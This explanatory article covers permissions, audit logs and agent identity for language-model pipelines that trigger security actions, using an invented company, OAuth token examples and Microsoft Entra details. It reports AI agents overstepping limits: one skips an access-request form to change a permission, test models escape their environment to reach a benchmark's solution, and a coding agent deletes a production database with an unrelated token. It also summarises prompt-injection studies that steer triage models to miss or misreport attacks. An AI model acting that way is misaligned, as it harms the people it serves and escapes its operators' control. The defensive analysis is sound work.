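# Permissions, audit logs and ownership when AI models trigger security actions

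## How a model's output becomes a security change

Security automation is software that carries out security responses, such as quarantining an email or disabling an account, without a person performing each step. In its older form, the software responds to a known kind of alert by running a playbook, a sequence of steps that someone wrote in advance for that kind of alert. Security teams have begun to use model-fed pipelines, in which the software sends the alert to a language model and uses the model's output to determine whether to run a response, which response to run, or which account or message to act on.

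Organisations usually let a model trigger security changes because there is too much work to do by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's national cyber agency, says in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, its guidance for security chiefs, that heavy dependence on manual work makes it hard to prioritise risks and investigate threats. The usual worry is that the software can lock out a legitimate user as quickly as an attacker.

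A hypothetical company has 4,000 staff accounts, 40 of which belong to administrators. It gets 120 account alerts a day, and an analyst would need ten minutes for each, or twenty hours of work a day in total. So the company has a model read each alert, the account's sign-in history and any related suspicious email that staff have reported. The model can propose four responses, which differ greatly in how much damage they do when they are wrong.

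| Proposed response | What changes | Who suffers from a mistake | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the message | One email leaves an inbox | The recipient, who may miss real correspondence | Release the message |
| End the user's sessions | Every device using the account has to sign in again | One person, for a few minutes | The user signs in again |
| Disable the account | Nobody can sign in to it | One person, until somebody notices | An administrator re-enables it |
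| Change the sign-in policy for everyone | The conditions for signing in to any account | Up to 4,000 people, the 40 administrators among them | An administrator restores the old policy, if one can still sign in |

### From alert to changed system

In this example, an employee named Priya reports an email at 9:04 a.m. that asked her to confirm her password. At 9:20, someone signs in to her account from a country where she has never worked. This triggers a detection rule, which writes a record to the alert store, the database where the company's detection tools save their findings. The record contains the account's identifier, the time, the network address and the rule's name.

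Ordinary code watching the alert store then picks up the new record, fetches Priya's sign-in history and the email she reported, and sends all of it to the model as one block of text with instructions at the top. The instructions require a reply in a fixed form: one response from the list of four, one target, and a short reason. The reply for Priya amounts to "end sessions, this account, foreign sign-in sixteen minutes after a reported phishing email".

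At this point the model has produced a couple of dozen words, and nothing has changed. The words have an effect only because other software is written to treat them as a request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction. Its diagram shows the agent and the reasoning model as separate components, and the agent may go back and forth several times to fetch tools and data for the model. Credentials belong with the surrounding software, and the model needs none.

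The request then reaches a policy gate, which is ordinary, non-model code that allows or refuses each proposed action under written rules. The company's rules might let the pipeline end sessions on any of the 3,960 ordinary accounts but require a person's approval for any action on the 40 administrator accounts. Priya is not an administrator, so her case passes. Unlike a model, the gate gives the same answer to the same proposal every time. Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that identical-looking prompts can lead an agent to different actions. They also want a central policy decision for each request, because if a system evaluates permissions only once, at start-up, an attacker who gets in later can exploit the stale "allow".

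Once the action passes the gate, the playbook runs. For "end sessions", it looks up Priya's identifier, revokes her sessions, texts her an explanation and opens a ticket for the security team.

The target system revokes the sessions. Here that system is the company's directory, which holds the accounts and controls who can sign in. The playbook's request arrives with a token, a short-lived credential that identifies the caller and what the caller may do. The directory checks the token, checks that the account behind it has permission to revoke sessions, revokes them, and records the action in its own log. It doesn't receive the alert, the email or the model's reasoning, so it would have accepted the same token and carried out the same request even if the model had misread the country or the attacker had worded the email to steer the model.

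### Four jobs for the model

Those parts can stay in place while the model does more of the work, and it is useful to specify exactly how much of the work has shifted to the model.

In the lightest arrangement, the model advises by summarising the case and recommending a response, and an analyst decides. The model has taken over the reading, but if the analyst ends Priya's sessions, she does so by hand, under her own account. The Australian Signals Directorate outlines a similar security operations centre, in which a platform correlates identity, device, network and cloud data and brings the important incidents to analysts. Over time, the organisation comes to trust the platform to suppress false positives. Suppose the model ranks the invented company's 120 daily alerts and the analyst reads only the top 30. The model has then settled the other 90 alone by leaving things as they were, and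 no target system has logged any of those cases. An advising model therefore stays outside the definition of a model-fed pipeline only for the alerts that a person reads.

Alternatively, a written rule picks the playbook and the model fills in its parameters. For example, a company might decide in advance that every confirmed password theft leads to a disabled account, and the model then identifies which account to disable. The typical mistake is to apply the correct action to the wrong person, because two employees have similar names or the email thread quotes a colleague's address. An outsider also wrote part of what the model reads, and can influence the target field through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction.

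A model that chooses the playbook also takes over the judgement of severity. In Priya's case, ending her sessions interrupts her for a few minutes, but a thief who has her password may sign in again. Disabling the account stops the thief but locks her out for the morning. Staff still write the list of playbooks and every step in each one, so the model cannot invent a response, though it can pick a drastic one for a trivial alert. The Australian Signals Directorate expects AI to run several playbooks in parallel at machine speed when incidents coincide, while people stay in charge of high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, it expects the AI to propose containment steps for human responders to review.

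Finally, the model can call tools itself. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching mailboxes, listing sign-ins, disabling an account or editing the policy. Instead of following a stored sequence, the model requests one call, receives the result and picks the next. People set only the goal, the list of tools and the permissions behind them in advance. This is attractive for attacks that fit no playbook, but it makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated.

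*A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in the identity technology trade publication Biometric Update, describes how its author's team tested an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and tried to change the permission directly. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such things happen, but it shows how a model can attempt a security change without an attacker involved. In the invented company, a tool-calling model instructed to stop a phishing campaign might find sixty recipients and choose one change to the sign-in policy because it is quicker than sixty separate account changes. Each step would look reasonable, but the policy change would affect 4,000 people.

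Whether a person must approve an action before it runs is a separate setting from the model's role. A tool-calling model may have to wait for a human at every step, while a model that only fills in a name may act without approval. A company can also give the model different roles for different actions. For example, it could let the model choose freely between quarantining a message and ending sessions, but limit it to advice on the sign-in policy.

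### The account ties permission, log and owner together

A permission is a setting in the target system that lets a given account do a given thing. An audit log records which account did what, and when. Ownership is an arrangement between people, in which a named workflow owner answers for what a pipeline does, from the triggering alert to the resulting change. The three depend on one another, because the account that holds the permission is the one that appears in the log, and anyone looking for the responsible person has to start with the account name in the log. Organisations often give them to different teams, which is understandable because they look like separate problems of access, storage and management.

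Suppose the invented company's pipeline acts under a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that it shares with a script that sets up new employees. The script needs to edit the sign-in policy, so the pipeline can edit it too, though nobody decided that it should. One night at 2:10 the policy changes, and in the morning 300 people cannot sign in. The log names the service account, but not which of the two programs made the change. No alarm went off, because the change was within the account's permissions. The engineer who created the account left in the spring, and the security and identity teams each believe the other owns it. The change looks authorised by every technical test, but nobody can identify a person who authorised it.

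The company cannot fix permissions, logs and ownership one at a time while the pipeline shares an account. Removing the policy permission would break the set-up script. Keeping logs for longer would produce more entries with the same ambiguous name. Anyone appointed to own the account would have to answer for another team's program. Giving the pipeline its own account would make all of these repairs possible.

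The same opinion piece in Biometric Update gives a hypothetical example of this from the requester's side. An employee asks an assistant for view access to a dashboard, and the assistant grants it through a shared administrator account. The grant looks legitimate because an administrator account made it, the log shows a service account, and there is no record of who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, reports that people commonly give agents their own credentials, a spreading habit that creates gaps in accountability. The log then points to a person who may not have been present when the agent acted. This is called impersonation, and it means the receiving system can identify only the person, whereas under delegation it can identify both the person and the software acting for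 them. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, bound to the user or system that operates it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, likewise requires agents to be distinct identities with their own lifecycle, governance and accountability.

A separate account is necessary but not enough. In one of the six agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments. Because all of this happens under a trusted agent identity, the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. The logs record the correct identity, but the agent has far too many privileges, and an attacker's payment approval leaves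 the same kind of record as a proper one.

### Where official guidance stands

No official standard for AI agents that trigger security actions has been finished. In a NIST concept paper open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, Booth and colleagues list three possible use cases for a demonstration project on agent identity. One is agents that analyse security information and "either take or recommend security actions". They say this case carries elevated risk because security data is sensitive, but they do not mention the other obvious risk, that such an agent could lock people out. They put the central questions to the public. One is how to establish least privilege, the rule that an account holds only the permissions its task requires, when an agent's necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Another is how an organisation can tie an agent's action to a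 human authorisation firmly enough that nobody can later disown it.

NIST received over 600 formal responses from the public, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session. *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a Biometric Update report from another conference, puts the number at around 650, most with dozens of pages attached. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, and on 27 October it added a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026).

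Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises these ten tenets. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Humans should be involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not meet every tenet.

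*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project of NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, is at an early stage. In November 2026 its page still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments", with a draft project description yet to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The final product will be a practice guide with example builds from NIST's laboratory. Until then, a team setting up a pipeline can work from NIST's principles but has no NIST-tested design to copy.

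The six agencies were blunter in May 2026. They said organisations should never give agentic AI broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use it only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggested considering simpler solutions first. Of the invented company's four responses, this advice allows quarantining a single message, perhaps allows ending one user's sessions, and plainly rules out changing the sign-in policy for everyone. The guidance concerns agents, which pursue loosely specified goals on their own, so a team could reasonably argue that it doesn't cover a model filling in one field of a fixed playbook. That model's permissions still need care, because the directory accepts the same token in either case.

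In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which also published that guidance, judged that agentic AI could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It made this judgement even after models under test at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, in search of a benchmark's solution, the incident that prompted the notice. The notice refers readers back to the May guidance, but its emphasis differs. It presents lower-risk uses as a starting point before an organisation expands an agent's autonomy and privileges, whereas the May text seems closer to limiting agents to those uses. Neither document includes measurements from pipelines in service to show how far that expansion can safely go.

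The Australian Signals Directorate's paper on opportunities comes closest to giving security teams a working rule, but its two instructions can conflict. It tells organisations to require human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", and also to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Ending Priya's sessions changes the state of a system, but it is also narrow, easy to approve in advance and over in minutes. The first instruction therefore requires a person to approve it at 9:20, while the second may allow the pipeline to go ahead alone.

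## Choosing the identity the pipeline acts under

The request to end Priya's sessions must reach the directory under some account, whether or not a person has to approve it. The company could use an employee's own account, a service account that several programs share, or an agent identity, which is an account used by only one AI agent. It could also combine an agent identity with authority that a person delegates to it. In the comparison below, the person is Tomas, a fictional analyst at the company who is allowed to end sessions and disable ordinary accounts.

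| The pipeline acts under | Whose permissions apply | What the directory's log shows | When Tomas leaves | When a thief gets the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas's own account | Everything Tomas may do | Tomas | The pipeline stops once the company closes his account | The thief has Tomas's access and his name |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The service account | Nothing stops, and people may forget that the account exists | The thief has every program's access |
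| The agent's own identity | The agent's | The agent | The pipeline keeps running, but may need a new owner | The thief has the agent's access until the company disables that one identity |
| The agent's identity with delegation from Tomas | Those that Tomas has delegated | Tomas and the agent, if the directory records both | Somebody else has to delegate | The agent's credential is not enough without a token from Tomas, though a stolen delegated token works until it expires |

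Running the pipeline under an employee's account is the quickest option. The employee signs in once, the pipeline keeps the session, and it has every permission it needs, along with many it doesn't. When the employee leaves and the company closes the account, alerts keep arriving but the responses stop, and people may notice only after a real attack. The company may be tempted to leave the account open, but it would then have a privileged account whose owner no longer works there.

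A shared service account keeps working when an employee leaves, but it also creates the ambiguity behind the 2:10 policy change. A stolen credential is also harder to replace, because the security team has to update the pipeline and the script that sets up new employees at the same moment, or one of them stops working.

An agent identity avoids most of this with fairly ordinary mechanisms. Microsoft's directory product, Entra, offers one called Entra Agent ID. According to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), these identities build on service principals, the accounts that Entra already gives to applications, and add objects and sign-in procedures specific to agents. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* justifies the new category by how briefly agents can exist. An application's account is designed for a stable service with a known owner, whereas an agent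 may last for minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. This argument barely applies to the invented company, which has one pipeline that will run for years. A plain service account that nothing else uses would give the company most of the benefit.

A separate identity also makes theft easier to spot, because an account with one job has a narrow range of normal behaviour. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), a third-party daily log of edits to Microsoft's manuals, lists the warning signs that Entra covered in November 2025. They include an agent accessing resources it doesn't usually use, a jump in its sign-ins, a failed attempt on a resource it has no right to, which can mean that an attacker is replaying its token, and a sign-in on behalf of a user whose account already looks compromised. Under delegation, whoever takes over Tomas's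 account may get the use of the agent too. Microsoft classed all of these signs as offline detections, which arrive after the sign-in, so a pipeline that works in seconds could make a thief's changes before any warning appeared.

### Putting two names in one token

Delegation depends on a credential that can name two parties. OAuth is a family of standards that lets software get limited access to a system without the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another that suits a particular target.

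Suppose that Tomas opens Priya's case at 9:25, agrees with the model's proposal and clicks "end sessions". The exchange could then run as follows.

1. Tomas has already signed in to the company's case-handling tool, which holds a token that represents him. The tool passes this token to the agent.
2. The agent contacts the company's token service (an "authorization server" in the standard) and proves its own identity. It submits Tomas's token as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It names the directory as the place where it will use the new token, and it requests a scope, meaning the set of actions, targets and conditions that a credential permits. Here it asks only to end sessions.
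3. The token service checks that both tokens are valid and that the agent may act for Tomas. Tomas's token can help with the second check if it has a `may_act` entry that names the agent. If a token is invalid, or company policy forbids the combination, the service returns an error.
4. Otherwise, the service issues a new token for the directory. In the standard's examples, one such token lasts for a minute and others for an hour.
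5. The agent sends the new token to the directory with a request to end Priya's sessions, and the directory ends them.

Once decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-token-service",
  "aud": "company-directory",
  "exp": 1791278760,
  "scope": "end-sessions",
  "sub": "tomas",
  "act": { "sub": "triage-agent" }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. OAuth tokens express the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the value here is 9:26 a.m. UTC on 6 October 2026. The `sub` line, short for "subject", identifies the person whose authority the request uses, and `act`, short for "actor", identifies the agent using it. Priya's account, which is under investigation, is the target rather than the subject, so the agent names it in the request itself and not in the token.

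If the agent submits only Tomas's token, the result is impersonation:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-token-service",
  "aud": "company-directory",
  "exp": 1791278760,
  "scope": "end-sessions",
  "sub": "tomas"
}
```

The directory would end Priya's sessions in either case. With the second token, however, it has no way to distinguish the agent from Tomas.

This matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose the company learns a month later that malicious emails had been steering the model, and an investigator wants a list of everything the agent changed. If the log includes `act`, the investigator can search for the agent's name. Without it, the agent's changes are mixed in with a month of Tomas's own, and he has no way to prove which were his.

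Some of this may be recoverable. Jones and colleagues note that other parts of the identity system might have a record of the impersonation, although the standard doesn't require one. The investigator could try to match the token service's records to the directory's by time, but that gets difficult if Tomas handled several cases in the same minute. A token may also carry a `client_id` identifying the registered software that requested it, which helps unless several agents share one registration.

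Adopting the standard doesn't guarantee delegation. Even when an agent submits both tokens, the token service determines whether the new token names both parties, so a team has to decode an issued token to check. The team also has to check that the directory copies `act`, the field that holds the second name, into its log. Otherwise, investigators won't find that name there.

Revocation is also a weakness, because the exchange happens once and doesn't tie the new token to the old one. If Tomas's manager withdraws his access seconds after the exchange, the agent's token can keep working until 9:26 unless the company's software passes the revocation along. An hour-long token could keep working for almost an hour.

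If the triage agent hands the job to a second agent, the new token can nest one `act` inside another, with the latest actor outermost. The standard requires the directory to base its decision only on the token's main claims and the latest actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. A directory rule that the triage agent may never touch an administrator's account would therefore not stop it from reaching that account through a second agent, although an investigator could see from the nested names what had happened.

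### How Microsoft moved an agent off its administrators' accounts

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent first ran under a person's account and later under its own. Conditional Access sets Entra's sign-in conditions, such as a second proof of identity, so it governs the most dangerous of the invented company's four responses. The agent looks for users and applications that no policy covers and suggests new policies or changes to existing ones. It entered public preview in April 2025, according to release notes in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*.

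During the preview, Microsoft told customers that the agent ran under the identity and permissions of the user who enabled it. Only a Security Administrator or Global Administrator could enable it, so a program on a daily schedule ran under one of the organisation's most powerful accounts.

Many organisations don't leave such roles switched on. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management lets an administrator activate a powerful role for a limited time, so an attacker who takes over the account at any other time gets much less access. This doesn't suit a scheduled agent, because nobody is there to activate the role before each run. Microsoft therefore advised customers not to set up the agent from an account that needed temporary elevation. Some runs failed because the account lacked its permissions when the agent started, and Microsoft's remedy was to remove the agent and enable it again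 from an account with standing permissions, the kind that careful security teams try to get rid of.

Some features required even more access. To make suggestions based on Intune, Microsoft's device management service, the agent had to run under an account with either the Global Administrator role or both the Conditional Access Administrator and Global Reader roles.

Microsoft changed this arrangement around its Ignite conference in November 2025. It told customers whose runs had failed that agents turned on after 17 November no longer use the identity of the person who activated them. According to the June 2026 version of Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, new installations default to an agent identity. A Security Administrator can switch an existing installation at any time by selecting "Create agent identity". The switch doesn't affect existing policies, recommendations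 or reports, but customers can't reverse it.

Entra gives the agent identity eleven permissions when an administrator creates it. Ten are read-only and cover data such as audit logs, user records, group membership and existing policies. Two of these ten cover device management, with much less access than a Global Administrator has. The eleventh, `Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO`, lets the agent create policies, apparently only in report-only mode, where Entra records what a policy would have done without enforcing it. In January 2026 Microsoft let the agent create these policies by default. By June it had turned this off by default, though the permission was still on the list. A product setting now stops the agent from creating policies by default, but the directory would presumably still accept the request.

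Nothing on the list covers edits to an existing policy, and Microsoft says the agent makes none until an administrator approves them. This suggests that approved edits run under the administrator's authority. It is less clear whose authority applies with the optional ServiceNow ticketing integration, still in preview in June, which lets the agent apply a change automatically once someone approves the ticket. A customer who turns this on should approve a harmless change and check which account appears in the directory's log.

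An administrator who distrusts agent identities can disable them across the whole organisation. However, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that products including the Conditional Access agent might then fail or fall back to a standard service principal without agent-specific tracking and controls.

Microsoft says the change brings better security, simpler management and greater flexibility, but gives no figures. The failed runs are firmer evidence for the change because they follow from the design. A scheduled agent needs permissions available at every run, which a well-protected administrator's account doesn't provide.

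### Whose name belongs on an unattended run

Delegation is the better choice when Tomas clicks the button. He made the decision, so the log should name him and the pipeline should be limited to his permissions. Microsoft calls this an attended run and says the agent can access only resources that the user has consented to and is authorised for. Delegation also protects against the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions tricks a program with broad permissions into using them. In Biometric Update's dashboard example, the system would have refused the grant if the assistant had had only the employee's permissions.

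When an alert arrives at 2:10 a.m., no one has requested the run it triggers. For unattended runs, Microsoft's agents sign in as themselves and act under their own authority. Jones and colleagues likewise treat a party acting on its own behalf as a case separate from delegation and impersonation.

A company may still want a human name in the log, and the obvious candidate is whoever set up the pipeline. Before the change, audit logs attributed the actions of Microsoft's Conditional Access agent to the user who had enabled it.

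Suppose Tomas set up the pipeline in March to run under his own credentials, and at 2:10 one October night it disables the finance director's account. The log records that Tomas disabled the account, although he was asleep and had never seen the alert. In the morning he has to explain a decision he didn't make. Entries like this also make the accurate entries about Tomas weaker evidence, because if he ever does misuse his access, he can plausibly blame the pipeline. Someone who stole his password would also be harder to notice, since colleagues have learned to ignore Tomas's name in the log at two in the morning.

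In March, Tomas gave standing authorisation, which is advance approval for a defined class of actions. A log with only the agent's name in it could let everybody avoid responsibility, so the company can record his approval separately, with its date and limits, and name an owner for the agent. Microsoft has begun to support this with templates that transfer an agent's sponsorship to someone else when its sponsor leaves.

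A company can use different identities for different steps. Microsoft's Access Review Agent, which helps reviewers decide who should keep their access to a system, uses two. Microsoft says the agent gathers information and saves recommendations under an agent identity, while the final decisions, which reviewers submit in a chat, use the reviewer's identity. The invented company's pipeline could similarly use the agent identity to read alerts and do anything the company lets it do alone at night, and use delegation whenever an analyst picks the response.

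In a mixed arrangement, a company that blocks risky agents through sign-in policies would need another policy, aimed at users, to cover the requests that Tomas delegates. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page from the same third-party tracker of Microsoft's manuals, reports that policies aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is the subject of the token. Agents also can't ask a user for consent, so the company has to grant the delegated permissions in advance.

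The word "impersonation" can be misleading. In Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*, an agent identity impersonates a user account that isn't an employee's and that only one agent identity can use. No employee is blamed for the agent's work, but an investigator who finds the account in a log still has to know that it doesn't belong to a human.

### Finished standards and drafts

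Jones and four co-authors published RFC 8693 in January 2020 through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Although its formal status is Proposed Standard, the IETF has reviewed and approved it, so companies can treat `sub`, `act` and `may_act` as settled. None of the three indicates whether an actor is an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person. In the standard's example of delegation, the actor is an administrator.

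McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards supply useful pieces but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify what sort of entity an actor is. Companies then have to rely on proprietary conventions, which makes it harder for their systems to work together. McGuinness proposes a profile to fill this gap.

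The proposal keeps three names separate. In Priya's case, `client_id` would identify the registered software, `sub` would identify Tomas as the source of the authority, and the `sub` inside `act` would identify the triage agent. McGuinness adds a `sub_profile` field, which would let the directory recognise the type of entity automatically. An investigator could then search for every change made by an AI agent without knowing each agent's name.

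This is still an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. McGuinness submitted it as an individual on 30 April 2026, and that version was set to expire on 1 November 2026. A company can build on `sub` and `act` now, but it will have to agree with each vendor on how a token marks its actor as an AI agent.

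## Setting what the pipeline may do

Giving the pipeline its own identity puts its name in the log, but its permissions determine how much harm it can do. The company should set those permissions on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes choose what the model proposes, because attackers write much of what the model reads. They choose the wording of phishing emails, the usernames they type into a sign-in page, the web addresses they request and the names of the files they leave behind, and detection tools record all of this as evidence.

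This makes the pipeline a natural confused deputy. Suppose a fraudster wants the company's finance director locked out on the afternoon of a large payment. The fraudster has no directory account and can't disable anyone, but the pipeline can, and it reads email from strangers. If the fraudster's text leads the model to name the finance director, the directory will accept the pipeline's valid token. Stronger authentication wouldn't help, because nobody has faked an identity. Nor would delegation help when the pipeline runs unattended, so the company has to limit what the pipeline may do.

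### How easily text can steer a triage model

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often manipulative text in security logs misleads a model. They ran 48 tests, one for each combination of four styles of manipulation, four levels of defence and three jobs (labelling a log, summarising it and recommending a response). Each test used 120 malicious and 80 harmless synthetic logs. They added the manipulative text to one field of every malicious log, always one that a real attacker could fill in. All the tests used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

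Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never led the model to label a malicious log harmless. False claims of authority did so for 68% of malicious logs when the model had no defences. Telling the model that the fields were untrusted data cut this to 15%, but the rate was 33% when the researchers also required a fixed reply format. The invented company's fixed reply format therefore doesn't protect against wrong replies. Summaries were more vulnerable. Without defences, text that imitated the log's structure succeeded 96% of the time, usually by making the model omit or play down the attack.

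The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the strongest defence. A competent attacker would do better than either average, because both include styles of manipulation that almost never worked.

Pandey and Bhujang gave the attacker one try per log. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, let the attacker learn from failed attempts in a simulated network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. A second model, acting as the attacker, wrote text for the fields that an attacker controls, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, wrongly closed 19 of 46 attack cases before any manipulation. The attacker got past it in 22% of the remaining cases on the first attempt and in 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attack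 cases before any manipulation. The attacker got past it in 17% of the remaining cases on the first attempt, and the rate was still 17% within four attempts.

The successful texts gave false but ordinary explanations for the activity and contained no instructions. A warning to treat every field as data can't stop them, because a model can treat a false explanation as data and still base its decision on it.

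In both experiments, the attacker wanted the model to overlook an attack. Narrow permissions don't prevent this, because the pipeline needs no permission to take no action, but the company can limit which alerts the model may close. In Canale's complete pipeline, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts to analysts whatever the model concluded. These rules covered 102 of the 127 attacks the pipeline had detected, and the adaptive attacker then failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. Seven is a small number, though, and in three newly generated simulations the same pipeline lost four attacks without any manipulation.

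There is less evidence about attackers who want the model to act. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an experiment in which crafted requests planted false monitoring data and steered IT-operations agents into compromising the systems they managed. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked those attacks. A model can also do damage without being manipulated. In Canale's simulation, when the model's verdicts triggered containment automatically, 2 of the 16 actions a day hit harmless activity. The simulation had dozens of attacks a day among 200 people, far more than a real company would see, so the share of mistaken actions would probably be larger in practice.

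### Writing the rules

The company can start by listing everything the pipeline does, including things that don't seem like actions. Closing an alert belongs on the list because wrongly closing one leaves an attacker free to continue. Asking an outside service about a network address also belongs there because the query reveals what the company is investigating.

The list should also record what each credential permits, which may be far more than its name suggests. In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting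 company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove custom domains. He says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. This is Crane's own account, although he quotes Railway's chief executive replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". He later confirmed that the data had been recovered. No attacker was involved, and the agent wasn't doing security work. The agent wrote a "confession", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The token's permissions better explain how one wrong guess could delete a database.

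The agent had also been instructed never to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Such instructions are common, and often nothing enforces them. Shah and Kathrotia cite research that found no matching control in the surrounding software for 84–96% of the security rules in the rule files developers give to agents. Adding "never touch administrator accounts" to the invented company's prompt would likewise leave the permission in place.

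#### Reading and changing

The next step is to separate tools that only read data from tools that can change something. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts 69 tools by hand from AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under prompt injection. Of these, 44 only read the user's own data, 24 write something or act on the outside world, and one fetches web pages. Fetching web pages has its own category because an agent can leak data in the address it requests. The paper allows the 44 local reads without further checks, on the argument that an injected read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something.

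That argument must be applied carefully at the invented company, because its playbook texts users and opens tickets. If the model could write the texts, it could put the contents of one person's mailbox into a message to someone else. The company can use fixed wording for the texts and limit what the model reads. For Priya's case, the model needs a month of sign-ins and the email she reported, but not the rest of her mailbox.

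#### Targets and values

Common software for building agents leaves checks on targets and values to the developer. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments. All three restrict which tools or actions a model can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised before the call runs. If a model called a "disable account" tool with the finance director's identifier, a default LangChain set-up would find the tool, confirm that the identifier had a valid format, and run the tool.

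Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a mock payment system, in which LangChain's default path carried out an unauthorised change of payout account. He did not test a live service, and developers can add the missing check themselves. The check matters more when a company uses cheap models, which it may well do to handle a high volume of alerts. In his companion test of 27 models, the inexpensive ones attempted an unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for flagship models.

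The missing check belongs in the policy gate. A rule for the company's most damaging permitted action could read:

```text
allow "disable account" when
    the target is on the list of ordinary accounts
    and a detection rule recorded a successful suspicious
        sign-in to the target in the past 60 minutes
    and the pipeline has disabled fewer than 5 accounts
        in the past 60 minutes
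    and fewer than 10 in the past 24 hours
refuse everything else, including any request that causes an error
```

The word "successful" matters because anyone on the internet can make a failed attempt to sign in to the finance director's account. If failed attempts were enough to trigger the action, an outsider could choose its target without fooling the model.

The rule also checks whether the target is on the list of ordinary accounts, rather than whether it is missing from the list of administrators, because an administrator's account might have an alias or an old identifier that the administrator list omits. Mellafe Zuvic found a similar mistake in a prototype of ScopeGate, the gate he built. The prototype refused payments above a ceiling, but it let through the special value "not a number" because that value is not above anything. The repaired version requires a real number within the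 range. In small tests by Mellafe Zuvic himself, it blocked all 48 altered requests and all 29 attempts by an adaptive attacker, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls.

#### Caps, expiry and a second check

The cap on how many accounts the pipeline may disable should be based on past need. If analysts at the company have never disabled more than four accounts in an hour, a cap of five an hour is enough for ordinary use. When the pipeline reaches the cap, the gate should stop and alert a person. Queuing the extra requests would only spread the damage over a longer period. The cap would also slow the response to a real emergency. If a phishing campaign captured sixty accounts, a pipeline limited to ten a day would need six days to disable them, so analysts would have to take over.

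Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen token, since a thief can use a five-minute token for at most five minutes. They don't protect against a steered model, because the pipeline obtains a fresh token for every case.

A thief with the pipeline's credential can also skip the gate and call the directory directly. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a gate can run inside the application, in a proxy beside it or in a central gateway, but protects only if every call that changes something passes through it. The directory therefore has to enforce the limits too. The company can give the pipeline's account a role that covers only ordinary accounts and can't change the sign-in policy. If the directory can't count actions per hour, the company can keep the credential in a small separate service that does, and let the pipeline call only that service.

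### The permissions and the worst case

With these rules, the invented company's pipeline could have the following permissions when it acts alone.

| Action | Permitted targets | Conditions | Cap | Permission at the target system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
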